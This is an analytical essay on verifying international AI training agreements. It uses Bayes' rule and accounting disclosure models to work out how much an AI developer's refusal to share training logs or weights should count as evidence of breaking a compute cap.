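# Secrecy costs and the meaning of refusal when AI developers withhold verification data

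## What inspectors would ask for and why a refusal is ambiguous

Verification, in AI governance, means checking that the companies and governments that build AI systems keep to rules they have accepted. Inspectors tend to need the information that developers guard most closely. Some developers will therefore refuse to share it, and inspectors then have to decide how much a refusal should count against the developer.

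Suppose two governments agree that no developer may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An inspector learns that a developer finished a large training run in the spring and asks for the logs. The developer refuses. Its lawyers write that the run stayed under the cap, and that the logs would let a rival reconstruct training methods that took years to work out. Everything in the letter may be true, but a developer that had broken the cap would send the same letter.

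The case is hypothetical but close to existing proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, assumes a milder agreement, in which the same two countries could keep training large models but would have to declare every run above a set amount of computation in advance and accept monitoring of it. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

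Proposals of this sort limit computation largely because inspectors can hope to count it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the size of a training run as a proxy for risk that works some of the time. Daley adds that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, all of which leave traces before the model is finished. He doesn't expect the proxy to last, because developers can also get new abilities out of a model without another training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

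As of early December 2026, no agreement of this kind appears to be in force. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should keep control of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Six American technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September and have until the end of the year to hire outside auditors, iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

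### Weights, architectures and training logs

Verification data are the records or access that inspectors demand to check compliance. For AI training, these are mainly the model's weights, architecture and training logs.

The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. The architecture is the design the weights fit into, which sets how many layers of calculation there are, how wide each one is, and how information passes between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the architecture as part of a developer's "code", along with the procedure that adjusts the weights and the settings for that procedure. Training logs are the records of a training run. They typically cover which chips ran and when, how much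 data they processed, which version of the code was in use, how fast the model's errors fell, and where the developer saved checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights.

How much of this an inspector needs depends on the rule. The cap in the opening case limits the size of a training run. Baker and colleagues note that training compute is a function of the architecture and the training data. For the transformer, the most common design, the rule of thumb is about six operations per weight per token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. As an illustration, not a published estimate, a developer might claim a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text.

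6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

That total is well under the legal cap. With 40 trillion tokens, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the cap. The file of weights would be the same size in both cases, so an inspector who had only the weights couldn't tell which run took place by counting them. Knowing the architecture would help a little, because some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and the rule of thumb should count only that fraction. But the inspector would still need the logs to find the number of tokens.

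An inspector would also want to check the logs against other evidence, most obviously chip time, since a dishonest developer could record 20 trillion tokens and train on 40 trillion. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips need about 87 days for the declared run and about 174 days for the illegal one. Three extra months of work by 20,000 chips would be hard to explain. Scher and Thiergart describe a general version of this check, called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

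Other rules concern how a developer trained a model, whatever its size. Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules that would require safety practices in the architecture, data and code, or halt further work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. To check a halt, an inspector needs both the logs and the architecture to trace a model's history, because a new and stronger model might descend from the forbidden one. The logs would matter much less for some other rules. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An inspector could presumably check such a limit only by running the model, which requires the weights or supervised access to them.

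Inspectors would also need to confirm that they are testing the right model, since a developer could offer a harmless one for testing and keep a different one in service. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those in deployment or training. Comparing two files is easy once the inspector has access to both. Tying a file to a particular training run takes more work. The verifier might start from a checkpoint, repeat a stretch of the training, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint in the logs. This requires the weights, code, data and logs, which is about everything a developer has to give. Researchers are working on ways to run such checks without exposing the contents, but many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues review still need to be built or stress-tested. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China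 Verification of Frontier AI*, also describe the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity.

### Why a developer that kept the rule might refuse

A party's secrecy cost is the loss it suffers by disclosing information, apart from any penalty for a violation. Daley suggests what this could include. To find out whether a training run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training work itself. From this, the monitor could also learn things unrelated to whether the developer exceeded the threshold: how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites also do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process.

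Negotiators ran into the same difficulty over nuclear testing. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, where they could also spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. If they had agreed to a ban with three inspections, a Soviet refusal of a fourth would have been equally consistent with a hidden explosion and an ordinary dislike of foreign agents.

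A developer that is breaking the rules also has secrets, probably much the same ones as a compliant developer, and it has a further reason to keep inspectors out. Either kind of developer can refuse and give the same reason, so inspectors can't tell them apart from the refusal and the stated reason alone.

### Types, Bayes' rule and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do, has a standard way to model this. A verifier demands the data and decides what a refusal means. Each developer is either compliant, meaning it has kept the rule, or a violator. This is the developer's type, which it knows but the verifier does not. The verifier's prior, π, is the probability it puts on a violation before it hears the developer's answer. Its suspicion, μ, is the revised probability after a refusal.

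Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. Say a hundred developers receive the demand and ten of them are violators, so that the prior is 10%. All ten violators refuse, because genuine logs would convict them and, for the moment, they have no way to forge any. Of the ninety compliant developers, half have secrets they value more than being cleared, and these forty-five refuse as well. The verifier is now looking at fifty-five refusals, ten of which come from violators. Ten out of fifty-five is about 18%. With r for the innocent refusal rate, the share of compliant developers who refuse, the same calculation reads:

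μ = π / (π + (1 − π) × r) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18

So a refusal nearly doubles the probability of a violation, but the developer is still more than four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. A verifier that punished every refusal would punish forty-five compliant developers along with the ten violators. The other forty-five compliant developers have shown their logs and been cleared.

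The odds of a violation were one to nine before the demand and are two to nine after the refusal. A refusal multiplies the odds by 1/r whatever the prior was, so the factor is two when half of the innocent refuse. The final probability depends a good deal on the prior. The 10% might suit a routine demand that goes to everyone. Daley's secretariat would ask for access only after other evidence had pointed to a breach, and if that evidence had already raised the probability to 50%, the same refusal would raise it to 67%.

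Nothing so far explains why half of the compliant developers refuse. Real developers would consider how the verifier will react when deciding whether to refuse, and the verifier's reaction depends on which developers it expects to refuse. An equilibrium is a combination of choices and beliefs in which each developer does the best it can for itself given how the verifier interprets refusals, and the verifier interprets them correctly given what each type of developer does.

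In the example, a suspicion of 18% presumably has some unpleasant consequence for a developer that refuses, such as closer inspection or the loss of a license. If half of the compliant developers would rather accept this than disclose, the 18% figure is consistent with their behavior. If only a quarter would, the rest hand over their logs. Fewer refusals then come from compliant developers, so suspicion of those who still refuse rises to about 31%. If the consequences grow with the suspicion, a few more compliant developers may now decide to disclose, which raises suspicion again. Economists call this process unraveling when it continues until everyone assumes the worst about any developer that refuses.

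In a separating equilibrium, every violator refuses and every compliant developer discloses, so a refusal amounts to proof of a violation. In a pooling equilibrium, both types do the same thing. If everyone refuses, the inspector learns nothing by asking, and suspicion stays at the prior of 10%. In a partial pooling equilibrium, violators and some compliant developers refuse, while the other compliant developers disclose. The 18% figure applies to this case, and most real disputes over training logs would very likely fall into it too.

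A verifier can't settle by decree which of these cases it faces, because that is a question of fact. It can announce that it will presume a violation whenever a developer refuses, and Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for this. The threat may well lead some compliant developers to disclose. But if other compliant developers still refuse because they value their secrets more than avoiding the penalty, the presumption will be wrong about them.

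How much a verifier learns from a refusal therefore depends on r, which depends on how much compliant developers would lose by opening their records, compared with what they would lose by keeping them closed. If these legitimate secrecy costs are small, nearly every compliant developer discloses, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a violation. If the costs are large and common, many compliant developers also refuse, and a violator is harder to tell apart from them. The verifier needs to know how large the costs must be before it learns little from a refusal.

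## Why firms stay silent below a threshold

Accounting researchers studied a version of this problem decades before anyone proposed inspecting training runs. A company's managers usually know more about its prospects than investors do. The law makes them publish only part of what they know, and they choose whether to reveal the rest. Rational investors ought to suspect managers who stay silent, and the earliest theory implied that no manager ever would. Managers do stay silent, so researchers built later models to find what the theory had left out.

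### When disclosure is free

The original argument dates from 1981, when Milgrom applied it in *Good News and Bad News* to a salesman deciding what to tell a buyer about his product. A buyer who expects the salesman to mention anything favorable will assume that whatever he leaves out is unfavorable. Sanford Grossman made much the same argument that year in an article on warranties and product quality.

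Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can choose whether to disclose theirs. If only those with at least 3.8 disclose, the others average 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then looks worse than they are and does better by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 wants to disclose too. The next average is 2.225. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to disclose.

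Everyone can work out where these rounds lead without going through them. Suppose investors pay a price P for any silent firm, equal to the average value of the silent firms. Every firm worth more than P discloses, which leaves only firms worth P or less. The average value of those firms must be lower than P, unless all of them are worth the lowest possible amount. So the only price investors can consistently put on silence is the lowest one, a result called complete unraveling.

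With just two types, as in the inspection of a training run, the argument takes a single step and ends in the separating equilibrium.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free, which also means that nobody can use the information against the firm afterwards. What the firm discloses also has to be true, and the audience has to be able to check it. If a student could print a fake transcript, the process would stop at once. Dye (1986) states in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements about what they know.

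Vagueness alone wouldn't let a manager hide what he knows. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001), a survey of the field, describes models in which a manager may be imprecise but may not lie. A manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share might announce "at least $1". Investors assume the worst figure consistent with the announcement, which is $1, so the manager gains nothing. If the manager can lie without penalty, he can convey at most a rough range, and the range tends to get rougher as his interests diverge from his audience's.

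Investors also have to know that the firm holds the information and be skeptical enough to assume the worst when the firm doesn't disclose it. Real audiences may not be that skeptical, and experimenters have since tested how people interpret silence. If some buyers give a silent seller the benefit of the doubt, a seller with a poor product has a reason to say nothing.

### A fixed cost of disclosure

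Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In their models, a firm that discloses incurs a cost, c, such as an auditor's fee or the damage done when competitors read the announcement. In the basic version, c is the same whatever the firm reveals.

A firm worth x that discloses is left with x − c. If it stays silent, it gets the average value of all the silent firms. Since every firm faces the same cost and the same price for silence, firms with higher values gain more from disclosing. There is therefore a threshold, t, above which firms disclose and below which they don't. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

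t − c = E[x | x ≤ t]

The right-hand side is the average value of the firms worth t or less. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this average is t/2. The equation becomes t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. Suijs (1999) uses this case as his example in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

When disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the lowest fifth of firms stay silent. Investors value each silent firm at 0.1. A firm worth 0.15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05, while a firm worth 0.3 discloses because it would still have 0.2.

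The grade argument still applies here, but it stops before every firm discloses. If every firm starts out silent, investors pay 0.5 for each, and firms worth more than 0.6 disclose. The remaining firms are worth 0.3 on average, so those worth more than 0.4 disclose too. The cut-off then falls to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, each step half the size of the last, and never drops below 0.2.

The same formula gives the results for other costs:

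| Cost of disclosure, c | Threshold, t | Share of firms silent | Value investors put on a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.50 or more | none | all | 0.50 |

If disclosing costs 0.5, even the best possible firm has only 0.5 left afterward. It could get the same amount by staying silent, because investors pay the average value for every firm when none discloses.

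The rows with higher costs show how silence becomes ambiguous. When the cost is 0.4, investors who see no announcement value a firm at 0.4, even if it is worth 0.75, well above average. Its managers could correct them, but the firm would then have only 0.35 left. A firm worth nothing is also valued at 0.4. That figure is the correct average for silent firms, but nearly all of them are worth more or less than that. Zhu (2015) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, her slides on the 1983 paper, that investors can't tell whether a manager withheld bad news or good news that wasn't good enough to justify the cost.

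### Verrecchia's theorem

Verrecchia's own model is somewhat more general. Firm values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The manager sees a signal of the firm's value that may contain error, and investors may pay less for a firm when they are less certain what it is worth. He proves that for any positive cost of disclosure there is exactly one threshold, and that the threshold rises with the cost.

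The reason is easiest to see when the manager's signal is exact and investors don't mind risk. The gap between a value t and the average of all values below it is close to zero far down the left tail of the bell curve, and it keeps growing without limit as t increases. The gap therefore equals c at only one value of t, and that value is higher when c is larger.

In this simple case, where firm values follow a bell curve, a cost of about half a standard deviation of those values keeps the lowest 16% of firms silent. A cost of 0.8 standard deviations silences half of all firms, and a cost of 1.3 silences about 84%. Unlike in the uniform case, some firms disclose however high the cost is, because a bell curve always includes a few firms valuable enough for disclosure to be worthwhile.

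How many firms stay silent depends on the cost of disclosure relative to the spread of firms' values. If values varied ten times as much and the cost stayed the same, far fewer firms would stay silent, because the good ones would gain more by standing out. Something similar should hold for inspections. A developer that stays silent because of a given cost when the consequences are mild may not do so when it stands to lose its license.

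The cost may also fall over time, as commercial secrets lose their value. The threshold would then fall too, and firms would release mediocre news later than good news. Zhu points out that this could connect the theory to evidence on when companies report late.

Smith notes that the equation has a single solution for a class of distributions that includes the normal, but other distributions can have more than one threshold. This can happen when values bunch together. In an example that isn't in his slides, a hundred firms face a disclosure cost of 10, and ten are worth about 0, eighty about 50 and ten about 100. Whether investors expect the eighty to disclose or stay silent, they turn out to be right. If they expect disclosure, they value silence at 0, so the eighty disclose and keep 40 each. If they expect silence, they value the average silent firm at about 44, which is more than 40, so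 the eighty stay silent.

Smith also shows that when two thresholds are possible, no firm is worse off under the higher one. In the illustration, the ten best firms disclose either way and keep 90. Under the higher threshold, the eighty middle firms get 44 instead of 40, and the ten worthless firms get 44 instead of nothing. An inspector would prefer the lower threshold. Knowing the size of the cost may therefore not be enough to interpret a refusal, because the same cost can be consistent with two different disclosure thresholds.

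### Firms with nothing to disclose

Firms can stay silent even when disclosure is free, if some of them have no information to disclose. Ronald Dye published this model in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. Managers receive information with some probability. Those who receive none can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to be among them.

Suppose that 20 firms in a hundred have no information and that values are again uniform between 0 and 1. The 20 firms are worth 0.5 on average. Of the other 80, those below the threshold t hide, which makes 80t firms worth t/2 on average. A firm at the threshold pays nothing to disclose, so it is indifferent when t equals the average value of all the silent firms:

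t = (20 × 0.5 + 80t × t/2) / (20 + 80t)

The threshold is about 0.31. Nearly 25 firms stay silent because their results fall below it, and 20 stay silent because they have no results to disclose, so most of the silent firms are withholding results deliberately.

A few firms without information allow many others to hide. If only ten firms in a thousand lacked information, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 0.09. Investors would value a silent firm at 0.09, and some 90 firms worth less than that would stay silent too. If half of all firms had no information, the threshold would be about 0.41. Smith shows that the threshold can never reach the average value of all firms. It equals the value investors give a silent firm, which is a blend of that average, for the firms without information, and something lower, for the firms that are hiding.

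The difference between the two models matters for inspectors because good firms may choose silence when disclosure is costly, whereas only below-average firms choose it when firms are merely pretending to have no information.

Smith thinks the cost explanation fits better where managers obviously have the information. For example, companies redact contracts they must file with the regulator, and some managers on investor calls decline to answer questions about amounts, places and dates, though everyone assumes they know the answers. The Dye model fits cases like a drug trial, where outsiders can't tell whether the results have come in.

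A developer that has recently finished a large training run almost certainly has logs, so a refusal to hand them over seems more likely to reflect the cost of disclosure than a lack of information. Some developers might still claim that the records were incomplete, or that an old run predated any duty to keep them. Smith mentions that the uninformed firms in the model can also represent firms that know the answer but can't credibly convey it, which might describe a developer whose logs an inspector can't authenticate. Rules requiring tamper-evident records, as Daley proposes, would leave fewer such cases but wouldn't reduce the cost of opening the records.

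### Costs that come from competitors

A fixed cost is easy to work with, but it doesn't explain who does the damage or why the damage should be the same for good and bad news. Around 1990, researchers began to derive the cost from what competitors do with the information.

Whether a firm discloses good news depends largely on whether the news is also good for its rivals. Smith compares two cases. If a firm reveals that it has found a cheaper way to produce, its rivals expect it to sell more, so they cut their own output. The announcement pleases investors and discourages competitors, so the firm wants to make it and silence unravels. If the firm reveals that demand for the product is strong, rivals expand or new ones enter the market. The firm then has a reason to tell investors and a reason to keep the news from competitors.

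In 1990, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton modeled a market with one established firm and one that might enter. By Smith's account, the outcome depends on how likely the newcomer is to enter anyway. If the newcomer is optimistic about the market, or entry is cheap, the established firm can't do much to keep it out, so it discloses its information to impress investors. If the newcomer is pessimistic or entry is expensive, an announcement could change its decision, so the established firm may keep some or all of the information private.

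Alfred Wagenhofer's model of the same year is more general. The opponent, which might be a competitor, takes some harmful action if it believes the firm is worth more than a certain amount. Suijs explains that full disclosure is always one possible outcome. There may be another in which firms hide both bad news and some good news. Firms with good news stay silent to avoid the harmful action, but this works only if firms with bad news stay silent too. Otherwise the opponent would take silence as good news and act.

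In an illustrative example, firms' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the opponent attacks any firm it believes to be worth at least 0.6, and an attack reduces a firm's value by 0.55. In one possible outcome, only firms worth between about 0.49 and 0.6 disclose. The silent firms are worth about 0.49 on average, so the opponent doesn't attack them. A firm worth 1 would be left with 0.45 if it disclosed and was attacked, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at about 0.49. Nearly nine in ten firms stay silent, including all the most valuable ones.

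Suijs combined the opponent with a fixed cost of disclosure. Full disclosure is then no longer possible, however small that cost. In the uniform example, complete silence requires a disclosure cost of 0.5 without an opponent, but it becomes possible at 0.1 with one if the opponent starts attacking at a value between 0.5 and 0.6 and an attack costs the firm at least 0.4. Firms too weak to provoke an attack would gain too little from disclosure to justify the 0.1 cost, and stronger firms would lose too much to the opponent. Suijs also found cases in which weak firms pay to disclose their weakness to avoid attack, and only middling firms stay silent.

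A loss to competitors doesn't guarantee silence, though. Verrecchia's survey describes a market with two producers, only one of which knows how strong demand will be. If that firm reveals strong demand, its competitor produces more, which hurts the informed firm. But the informed firm also wants a high share price, and both investors and the competitor take silence as a sign of weak demand, so it ends up disclosing everything. The harm from disclosure shrinks as demand weakens, and near the bottom of the range it is too small to stop the unraveling. The firm faces no fixed loss for disclosing anything at all, which could have kept it silent.

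It isn't clear which of these models best fits AI developers. Smith suggests that assuming a constant cost may be reasonable when a disclosure helps competitors by giving them details they can use, rather than by changing their view of the market. Training logs seem to fit this description, since a rival that learned how a developer scheduled its data would benefit whether or not the run had exceeded a cap. For such records, the constant-cost model is probably a better guide than the more elaborate models that replaced it. Wagenhofer's model would fit better if a disclosure revealed that a developer was close to a breakthrough and a rival responded by speeding up.

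### Criticisms and replies

Verrecchia's survey lists three objections to the early models, including his own. One is that they assumed the cost instead of explaining it. He replies that uncertainty about whether a firm has any information can also explain its silence, as in Dye's model, and that models of competition show how a cost might arise. He isn't sure that the second reply adds much, because critics could say that deriving the loss teaches us little more once we know the information is valuable to competitors.

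Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) question the size of disclosure costs in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*. They observe that companies no longer have to mail reports to shareholders and already collect a great deal of information for their own use and for tax. They think competitors could still plausibly harm a company that discloses the progress of a patent application, but that such harm is much less plausible for earnings. A training log is more like the patent application in this respect.

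Another objection is that the early models let managers stay silent but not lie. Verrecchia answers that lawsuits and damaged careers deter lying and that auditors can check many of the figures. He accepts that this answer is weaker for forecasts, which nobody can audit yet. Honesty is a demanding assumption for AI inspections because an inspector would need a lot of evidence to confirm that a log is genuine.

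Verrecchia considers the objection about managers' motives the most awkward. In the models, managers want to raise the current share price, even if doing so harms the company's future. If disclosure raises the price briefly but loses secrets permanently, shareholders should forbid it. Verrecchia replies that employment contracts are incomplete and that a manager may leave before the long-term effects appear. A company may also need a high share price now because it is about to issue shares or use them to buy another firm. Models of competition can avoid the problem by having managers care about future profits. A developer under inspection has a simpler motive, avoiding a penalty, so the objection is much weaker outside the stock market.

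Verrecchia has two broader complaints about the literature. The first is that its results change with small changes in the assumptions. More competition leads to more disclosure in models of firms that might enter a market, but to less disclosure in models of firms already in it. The second is that researchers disagree about how the quality of a firm's information affects disclosure. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's earlier result that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. The survey cites other work that reached the opposite conclusion.

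A later paper, *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020), models firms whose disclosure costs rise with the amount of private information they have, which suggests that the two may not vary independently. This could well apply to AI, where the most detailed logs would be the most useful to both inspectors and competitors.

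Verrecchia also complains that leaving the choice to managers is wasteful. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.1, four firms in five pay to disclose. Firms end up with 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if all of them had promised in advance to say nothing. Investors pay the correct price on average in both cases, so disclosure only moves money from the worse firms to the better ones, and the amount spent on it is lost. He concludes that where managers do keep this discretion, the models probably leave out some reason for it.

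The case for promising silence doesn't apply to an arms-control agreement. An inspector wants to know which developer broke the rule, and that knowledge has a public value that the average share price doesn't capture. Smith notes that even for companies, a disclosure that costs the firm money may benefit others. The timing of the promise may matter more for AI. A developer that commits before a training run to open its records can't first check whether they contain anything worth hiding.

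## How large secrecy costs must be for a violator to blend in

The accounting models need only a few changes to describe an inspection. A search found no published paper that makes these changes, so the two-type model below and its numbers are illustrative.

The most closely related work addresses other problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a signaling game with two types of state, restrained and aggressive, to study competition over powerful AI. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a seller deciding how much information to share with a buyer who could take it without paying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is closer to the question here, but it argues in words rather than with a formal model. It starts from a claim by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets.

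### From share prices to sanctions

In Verrecchia's model, a firm's value can fall anywhere along a range. A developer under inspection is either compliant or a violator, with nothing in between. A compliant developer's records always contain the best possible news, so only its secrecy cost can make it refuse to share them.

Here a sanction takes the place of the share price. The developer loses S if a violation is established and μS if it refuses, where μ is the verifier's suspicion after the refusal. If the sanction is 100 and suspicion is 18%, the developer loses 18 by refusing. That loss could be an 18% chance of the full sanction, or a milder response such as extra inspections or a limit on buying chips. Investors mark a share down in proportion to their doubts because they would otherwise overpay. A verifier might instead prefer a fixed penalty for refusing, or do nothing until the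 evidence meets some standard of proof.

Disclosure also conclusively shows whether a developer complied, because nobody forges logs and inspectors raise no false alarms.

| | Loss from disclosing | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant developer | c | μS |
| Violator | S + c | μS |

A violator always refuses, because disclosure would bring the full sanction S and expose its secrets as well. A compliant developer discloses when its secrecy cost c is at most μS. The outcome therefore depends on μ, which in turn depends on how many compliant developers refuse.

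### One cost that everyone knows

Take the hundred developers from the earlier example, ten of them violators, and set the sanction at 100. Suppose that every compliant developer would lose 20 by disclosing, and that everyone knows this.

If all hundred developers refuse, suspicion stays at 10% and each loses 10 by refusing. No compliant developer would give up secrets worth 20 to avoid a loss of 10, so they all keep refusing. But if all ninety compliant developers disclose, a refusal proves guilt and the refuser loses 100. A compliant developer would rather lose 20, so they all keep disclosing.

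Both outcomes are equilibria, and each lasts because everyone expects it. The conditions for them are:

Universal refusal: c ≥ πS

Full disclosure by compliant developers: c ≤ S

With these numbers, compliant developers disclose when the secrecy cost is below 10, regardless of what they expect the others to do, so a refusal proves a violation. Above 100, they refuse even if the verifier will treat them as guilty. Between 10 and 100, the size of the cost doesn't determine what a refusal means.

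A violator can blend in completely once the common secrecy cost, as a fraction of the sanction, reaches the prior probability of a violation. With a prior of 10%, the cost has to be only a tenth of the sanction, which is a modest requirement. If the sanction is 100, a cost of 1 is enough for a routine demand with a prior of 1%. If other evidence has already raised the prior to 50%, the cost must be at least 50.

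There is one more equilibrium between the limits, in which some compliant developers disclose and others refuse although their costs are identical. They will only split like this if refusing costs exactly as much as disclosing, so μS must equal c. Putting μ = c/S into Bayes' rule gives the share who refuse:

r = π(S − c) / ((1 − π)c)

At a secrecy cost of 20, 44% of the compliant developers refuse, or forty of the ninety. With the ten violators, that makes fifty refusals, so suspicion is 20%. Refusing then costs 20, the same as disclosing.

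This balance is unstable. If a few of the forty disclose instead, suspicion rises above 20%, refusing becomes worse than disclosing for the rest, and every compliant developer ends up disclosing. If a few more refuse, suspicion falls and soon everybody refuses. The 44% is therefore best read as a tipping point. If an inspector can get the innocent refusal rate below it, the remaining compliant developers should disclose too.

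The tipping point falls quickly as the secrecy cost rises. At a cost of 50 it is 11%, so refusal becomes normal if ten of ninety compliant developers refuse. At 80 it is under 3%. Full disclosure remains possible at these costs, but a few developers refusing could end it.

In this model, a large enough sanction prevents universal refusal. If secrets are worth 20 and the sanction is above 200, the 10% suspicion that follows a universal refusal carries an expected sanction of more than 20, which exceeds the value of the secrets. False alarms would complicate this, because compliant developers would then fear a large sanction too.

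*The Manhattan Trap* can be read as arguing that states would be near the favorable limit. It suggests that they could fairly easily reduce what inspections reveal, for instance by keeping the clusters that train advanced models away from the computers that run military AI. It also expects a treaty on superintelligence to be so beneficial that states would accept a high risk of exposing some secrets. If refusing an inspection would put the treaty at risk, these claims correspond to a small c and a large S in the model. Whether c would fall below πS is harder to say, because a low prior makes πS smaller too.

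The prior probability that a developer is a violator may also change. When everyone refuses, violators and compliant developers both lose 10, so the inspection gives nobody a reason to obey the rule. When compliant developers disclose, they lose 20 and a violator loses 100, so breaking the rule leaves a developer about 80 worse off than obeying it. Universal refusal would therefore probably lead more developers to break the rule. With secrets worth 20, universal refusal could last until a fifth of developers were violators, after which compliant developers would rather disclose than be suspected along with violators.

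### Costs that only the developer knows

Real developers have different secrets, and an inspector can't see how much each would lose by revealing them. Suppose compliant developers' secrecy costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, C, and each developer knows only its own.

Those with costs below μS disclose. The share who refuse is r = 1 − μS/C, as long as μS is less than C. Bayes' rule then becomes:

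μ = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − μS/C))

which rearranges to:

(1 − π)(S/C)μ² − μ + π = 0

The smaller solution is the partial pooling outcome. The larger solution, if it is below 1, is another unstable tipping point.

With a prior of 10% and a sanction of 100, the results are:

| Highest secrecy cost, C | Suspicion after a refusal, μ | Innocent refusal rate, r | Compliant developers refusing, out of 90 | Can all compliant developers disclosing also be an equilibrium? |
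|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.5% | 95% | 85 | no |
| 100 | 11.1% | 89% | 80 | yes, but unstable |
| 50 | 13.1% | 74% | 66 | yes |
| 40 | 15.2% | 62% | 56 | yes |
| 36 | 20% | 44% | 40 | yes |
| below 36 | no partial pooling | | | yes, and it is the only one |

A violator is well hidden in most of these rows. Even when no compliant developer has secrets worth more than half the sanction, a refusal raises suspicion only from 10% to 13%.

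Lowering secrecy costs has little effect on suspicion at first. If the highest secrecy cost, C, falls from 200 to 100, suspicion rises by less than one percentage point. Suspicion reaches 20% when C is 36, and jumps to 100% just below 36 because partial pooling is no longer possible. Someone who halved C and saw almost no change in refusals could therefore conclude that the effort had failed, even though one more reduction would have been enough.

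To see why the jump happens, suppose C is 30 and everyone refuses at first. Suspicion is 10%, so the thirty compliant developers with costs below 10 disclose. Suspicion of the others rises to 14%, and thirteen more disclose. Further disclosures raise it to about 18%, 21%, 27% and then 54%. The penalty for refusing now exceeds 30, so every compliant developer discloses, which is the familiar unraveling. When C is 50, the same process stops at 13%, because too few developers have costs just above the penalty at each step.

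The process can also run in reverse. Suppose C is 100 and all ninety compliant developers have been disclosing, until one refuses. Suspicion of a refusal drops from 100% to 91%, and about eight developers now have secrecy costs higher than the penalty. After they refuse, suspicion falls to 55%, then 20%, then 12%, and settles at 11% with eighty compliant developers refusing. Full disclosure is more stable when C is 50, because about fourteen compliant developers would have to refuse before others followed.

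For priors below 50%, partial pooling disappears when C falls below 4π(1 − π)S, and at that limit, suspicion is twice the prior. If S is 100, the limit is 19 for a prior of 5% and 75 for a prior of 25%. When the prior is 50% or more, suspicion rises smoothly to 100% as C falls to S, and only one outcome is possible. So when a demand follows other evidence of a breach, the inspector starts with a higher prior and also has less need to worry about which outcome everyone expects.

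These exact figures assume that costs are evenly spread, and a few developers with very valuable secrets could change them a lot. If 5% of compliant developers would lose more by disclosing than from the whole sanction, they will always refuse, and suspicion can't exceed 69% even if all the others disclose. If 20% are in that position, the maximum is 36%.

Uncertainty about costs can help the inspector. With one known cost, universal refusal is possible once that cost reaches 10. With evenly spread costs, partial pooling is possible only if the maximum is at least 36, for an average of 18, because the developers with the lowest secrecy costs disclose first, which increases the pressure on the rest. But the same spread makes full disclosure harder to sustain at high costs, because an average above 50 puts some developers' costs above the sanction.

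*Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) studies private disclosure costs in Verrecchia's setting, where firms have a range of profits. When the market doesn't know firms' costs, low-cost firms disclose less because investors can't distinguish them from high-cost firms that stay silent despite decent results. High-cost firms disclose more because, if they stay silent, investors can't distinguish them from low-cost firms with worse results. This uncertainty raises the value of low-cost firms and lowers that of high-cost firms.

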